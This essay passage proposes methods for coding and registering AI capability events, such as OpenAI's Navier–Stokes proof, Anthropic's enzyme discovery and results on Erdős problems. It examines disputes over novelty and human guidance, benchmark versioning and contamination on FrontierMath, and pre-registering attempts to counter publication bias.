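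Privacy requires one exception to the log and the frozen releases. A court may order the registry to remove a victim's name, or an accusation may turn out to be false and damaging. The registry could store personal details outside the log and put only a fingerprint of them in it. A plain fingerprint of a name isn't safe, because anyone could test a list of likely names against it, so the program should mix in a long random number before computing it. If the registry later had to delete the details, it would also delete the random number and add an entry giving the date and the reason. It would also have to withdraw any frozen release that contained the details and issue the edited copy under a new number.

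## Can the same methods record what AI systems become able to do?

Companies like to publicise what their AI systems can do, so capability events often come with a date and a score, but this doesn't necessarily make them easier to code than incidents. "An AI solved the problem" can mean that a model worked alone for an hour, or that a company spent millions of dollars steering thousands of agents. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Terence Tao, forecasts that AI tools will soon handle a fair share of the work in research mathematics, with "reasonable levels of success, quality, supervision, and cost". A record of only the task and the date would not include any of these four details.

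A coder has to establish exactly what the system did, which model it was, what tools and human help it had, who checked the result, and whether that result was new.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that they can break down, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth external force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. Most of the record of this result can come from OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

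| Field | Code | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Breakdown under a smooth outside force | Computer-checked proof |
| Correct | Yes, confident | Computer-checked proof |
| Dates | Found 5 September, checked 6 September, announced 8 September | Company's statement |
| Model | Unnamed internal model, in at least two versions | Company's statement |
| Tools | Saved copy of the internet, ability to run code | Company's statement |
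| Scale | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours, 130 billion tokens (pieces of text) | Company's statement |
| Human help | Staff chose the problem, moved agents and shared ideas between groups | Company's statement |

A coder can record the proof's correctness with more certainty than almost anything in Seshat. OpenAI wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker tests every step, so the coder doesn't have to trust the company or understand fluid dynamics. The coder must also record which statement the proof establishes. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of breakdown with no outside force, as Tao reported that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. If the coder had recorded the September result only as "solved Navier–Stokes", the November result would look like a repeat.

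Even the start date needs a source, because the published accounts disagree. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) dates the agents' launch to 28 August, while OpenAI says it launched them on 1 September and began training the model on 28 August. OpenAI's version fits the other figures, since 88 hours from 1 September ends on 5 September.

The model is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to repeat the event. OpenAI has not named it, was still training it, and switched the agents to a newer version partway through. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the search that found the proof, although they can rerun the check on it.

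A record of what AI systems can do needs more than one code for human help. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of the related Euler problem, which leaves out viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and showed them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. If the only options were "autonomous" and "assisted", the coder would have to enter "assisted", just as they would if a mathematician had supplied the main idea. It would be better to code separately whether people chose the problem, suggested a method, decided which partial results to pursue, or wrote any of the proof.

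### Whose idea was it?

The question about method is the contentious one. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that Buckmaster, of New York University, and Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had shown by 15 August that the Euler equations break down under a smooth force. Buckmaster had been putting drafts of the work into Codex. When he learned that OpenAI's proof also used a smooth force, he called it "a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else working that way.

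"Did OpenAI take the idea?" is too broad to code, but it divides into questions on which the two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest:

| Question | OpenAI | Buckmaster | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a rumour about the pair's work prompt the attempt? | Yes | Yes | yes |
| Who first solved the Euler problem with a smooth force? | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Buckmaster and Alpöge |
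| Did OpenAI's staff or agents see the drafts? | No | Doesn't know | denied |
| Did the drafts help to improve the model? | Unlikely, but can't rule it out | Asked, and got no answer | unknown |
| Did the two teams use different methods? | Apparently | Disputes this | yes and no |

Other mathematicians can settle the last row by comparing the two public proofs. Buckmaster had not seen OpenAI's proof when he made his statement. Only OpenAI has the evidence on training, and the record should date each of its statements. In September it said that it could not rule out a contribution from "de-identified data" about the pair's use of its products. KDnuggets, in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026), reports a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Both statements can be true, because older drafts might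 have helped even if those from August did not. An editor who kept only the firmer statement would make the matter look more settled than it is.

The influence of published work is much clearer. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in Madrid. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story. A record that lists only the model or its owner would leave out their contribution.

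### A discovery that Lean can't check

In the same month, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses, which biologists also use to edit genes. Hunt (2026) reports in the CNN article *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that nobody yet knew what the new system does. A database record would therefore code its function as "unknown", and the codes for novelty and human guidance would be disputed.

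Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the reported discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them, the New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

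The record should split novelty into two variables, one for whether the system had been published and one for whether anyone had already found it. Anthropic could be right that nobody had published the system even if Mestre is right that the Copenhagen team had already found it. Dated drafts would help establish whether the team had.

The code for guidance determines what the event shows about AI. If Claude chose where to look, the event shows that it can find something unexpected in an enormous amount of data, but if a biologist told it which viruses and genes to examine, the event mostly shows that it can search quickly. The amount of guidance doesn't change how interesting the enzymes are. The prompts and the agents' transcripts would probably show who chose where to look, and until an outsider can read them, the registry should store Anthropic's account and Mestre's side by side.

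In both this case and the Navier–Stokes one, researchers had put unpublished work into a company's product before the company announced something similar. That is likely to happen again, so the codebook should have a standard question about it.

### Problems that only looked open

Novelty is also hard to code when nobody is accusing anyone. Thomas Bloom's website erdosproblems.com lists 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On that site, "open" roughly means that at least one mathematician looked for a published solution and didn't find one. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery* (2026), which describes running Google's Gemini on these problems, concludes that the ones Gemini solved had been open through "obscurity rather than difficulty". It also warns of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model may reproduce somebody's argument without crediting it.

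Tao started a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. Human Progress quotes a Scientific American article that drew on an early version, when AI had helped move about 100 problems to "solved". In most cases, AI had found an existing answer in the literature, but in at least two, a model had produced an original proof with little human input. Both kinds of help are useful, but "AI helped solve 100 problems" is misleading because it doesn't distinguish between them.

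Choosing a unit to count is also difficult, as it is for incidents. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an earlier project that ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements came from seven problems, some of which have several parts or variants, and the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of the seven. One of the other three depends on what "density" means. A coder could therefore enter nine, seven or four for the same work.

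A proof checker cannot establish whether a proof is novel. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. They contrast their own machine-checked test with First Proof, a project in which thirty referees reviewed 39 AI submissions without knowing who had produced them, and also judged their novelty and the accuracy of their citations. These judgements are more informative than Lean's confirmation that a proof is correct, but they are more subjective, and someone has to repeat the work for every new system. The proposed registry could use both methods, recording correctness at once and marking novelty "undecided" until at least two specialists have signed a code for it.

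### Scores and versions

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, avoid some of these difficulties because every model faces the same task. Even so, scores on one benchmark are not always comparable. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI runs. The best score was about 5 per cent at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the strongest models, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

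The test had changed in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 faults had caused Epoch to mark right answers as wrong, a flawless model would have scored only 62 per cent on the old version. Adjusting the 2025 score for this would raise it from 5 per cent to about 8, so the corrections explain little of the rise. They matter more for scores in the middle, because a model that scored 50 per cent on the old version might have been close to the highest score possible.

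The log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that Epoch also raised the models' token limit tenfold in November 2025, because more and more models were running out of tokens. Epoch gave the test a new version number and reran a selection of recent strong models. Comparing one of these with a model that was not rerun would mix differences in ability with the effect of the higher token limit.

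A model's reported score can depend on how many attempts are counted, even when each attempt gets the same score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one in OpenAI's web app and one in Epoch's usual set-up. The model solved six of the 48 private problems in each run, or 13 per cent, but not the same six. Counting every problem solved in either run would raise the score to 17 per cent.

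The record also has to name the evaluator. OpenAI has published FrontierMath scores that differ from Epoch's, and Epoch suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger set-up, more computing or a different selection of problems. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and can see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, which could give its models an unfair advantage. However, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 per cent of those it didn't, though the difference was not statistically significant. Readers can check this only because Epoch disclosed OpenAI's access.

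Epoch is also open about missing data. When it tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, network and other technical errors affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally marked these as incorrect. Counting missing answers as failures resembles the mistake behind the retracted *Nature* paper, but Epoch published the number affected, so readers can recalculate the score without them. Grok 4 got one problem right, which is about 2 per cent of all 48 problems or 2.5 per cent of the 40 unaffected ones.

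Epoch's corrections are more informative than Seshat's "minor issues fixed". In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems. For one it re-marked the saved answers, and for the other it reran every model that had scored above 10 per cent. The log lists the models that got each problem right and the new version number.

Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in all four tiers of the FrontierMath benchmark, yet an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the figure was 42 per cent by June, but that the corrected test ranked the models in much the same order.

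SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure, according to Epoch's page on it. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. A registry should keep the old scores and add a note with the date and reason for distrusting them. It should mark saturation in the same way. Otherwise, readers who see a chart of Tier 4 scores go flat after September 2026 might think that progress in mathematics had stopped.

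### The attempts nobody announces

Companies publish successes and seldom mention failures, so announced results have a bias that careful coding can't remove. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by Tao, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Solving five famous problems is stronger evidence of a model's ability if it attempted six than if it attempted six hundred.

The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark counts the problems models attempt as well as those they solve, so it can be used to calculate a success rate. It contains 68 conjectures, all unsolved in August 2026, that Bloom considered especially interesting and difficult. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and must write its proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 per cent, and that four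 other models solved none.

Epoch then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, mostly on larger budgets, and published the failures along with the successes. Counting the benchmark run, the model solved five of the problems at least once. It succeeded in 14 of roughly 190 attempts, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. The cheapest success cost $47. A company with the same results could truthfully announce that its AI had disproved an Erdős conjecture for $47, and readers would not know how unusual that was.

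A model that fails a problem on this benchmark may still be able to solve it. GPT-6 Astra failed on problem 1 within the $300 limit, but disproved it in two other attempts, for $405 and $1,384. The code for the failed attempt should therefore be "not solved within $300". Using Lean also adds to the cost. An OpenAI model's written proof settling another Erdős conjecture was 18 pages long, while the Lean version, which others produced, took 1.2 million lines.

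Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists which of its 68 problems have been solved, with or without AI. The list had 17 problems by 29 October 2026. It separates official runs from Epoch's less systematic attempts and from solutions found elsewhere, and only official runs count towards a model's score. For Epoch's own solutions, it links to the proof and the full transcript where these are public. A published solution may end up in a later model's training data, so Epoch can leave out problems that people or models had solved before that model's training ended.

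Companies could similarly register their own research attempts in advance, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Before starting, a company would file the problems, the model, the budget, the kinds of human help it would allow and an end date. At the end, it would report each problem as solved, unsolved or abandoned. OpenAI disclosed that it had tried all the open Millennium problems, and that more than half of its 300 billion tokens went on work other than Navier–Stokes. But it disclosed this alongside a success. If every group of agents had failed, outsiders might never have heard of the attempt.

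Public registration could do harm, though. In a Mastodon post that Live Science quotes, Tao said that even a rumour of progress on a major problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, which discourages mathematicians from sharing promising ideas. A public list of everyone's plans would make this worse. The proposed registry could instead accept sealed plans and drafts, publishing only a digital fingerprint of each plan until its end date. If Buckmaster and Alpöge had sealed their drafts on 15 August, they could have proved what they had by then without revealing it, although this would not show whether OpenAI's model had learned from the drafts.

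Sealing would let a company cheat by filing fifty plans and opening only the two that worked, so the registry would have to publish how many plans each company had left unopened past their end dates. The registry could not stop a company from trying a problem privately and registering only once success looked likely, and it would miss amateurs who try an Erdős problem over a weekend. Analysts should therefore calculate success rates from registered attempts alone and list other successes separately, as Epoch does.
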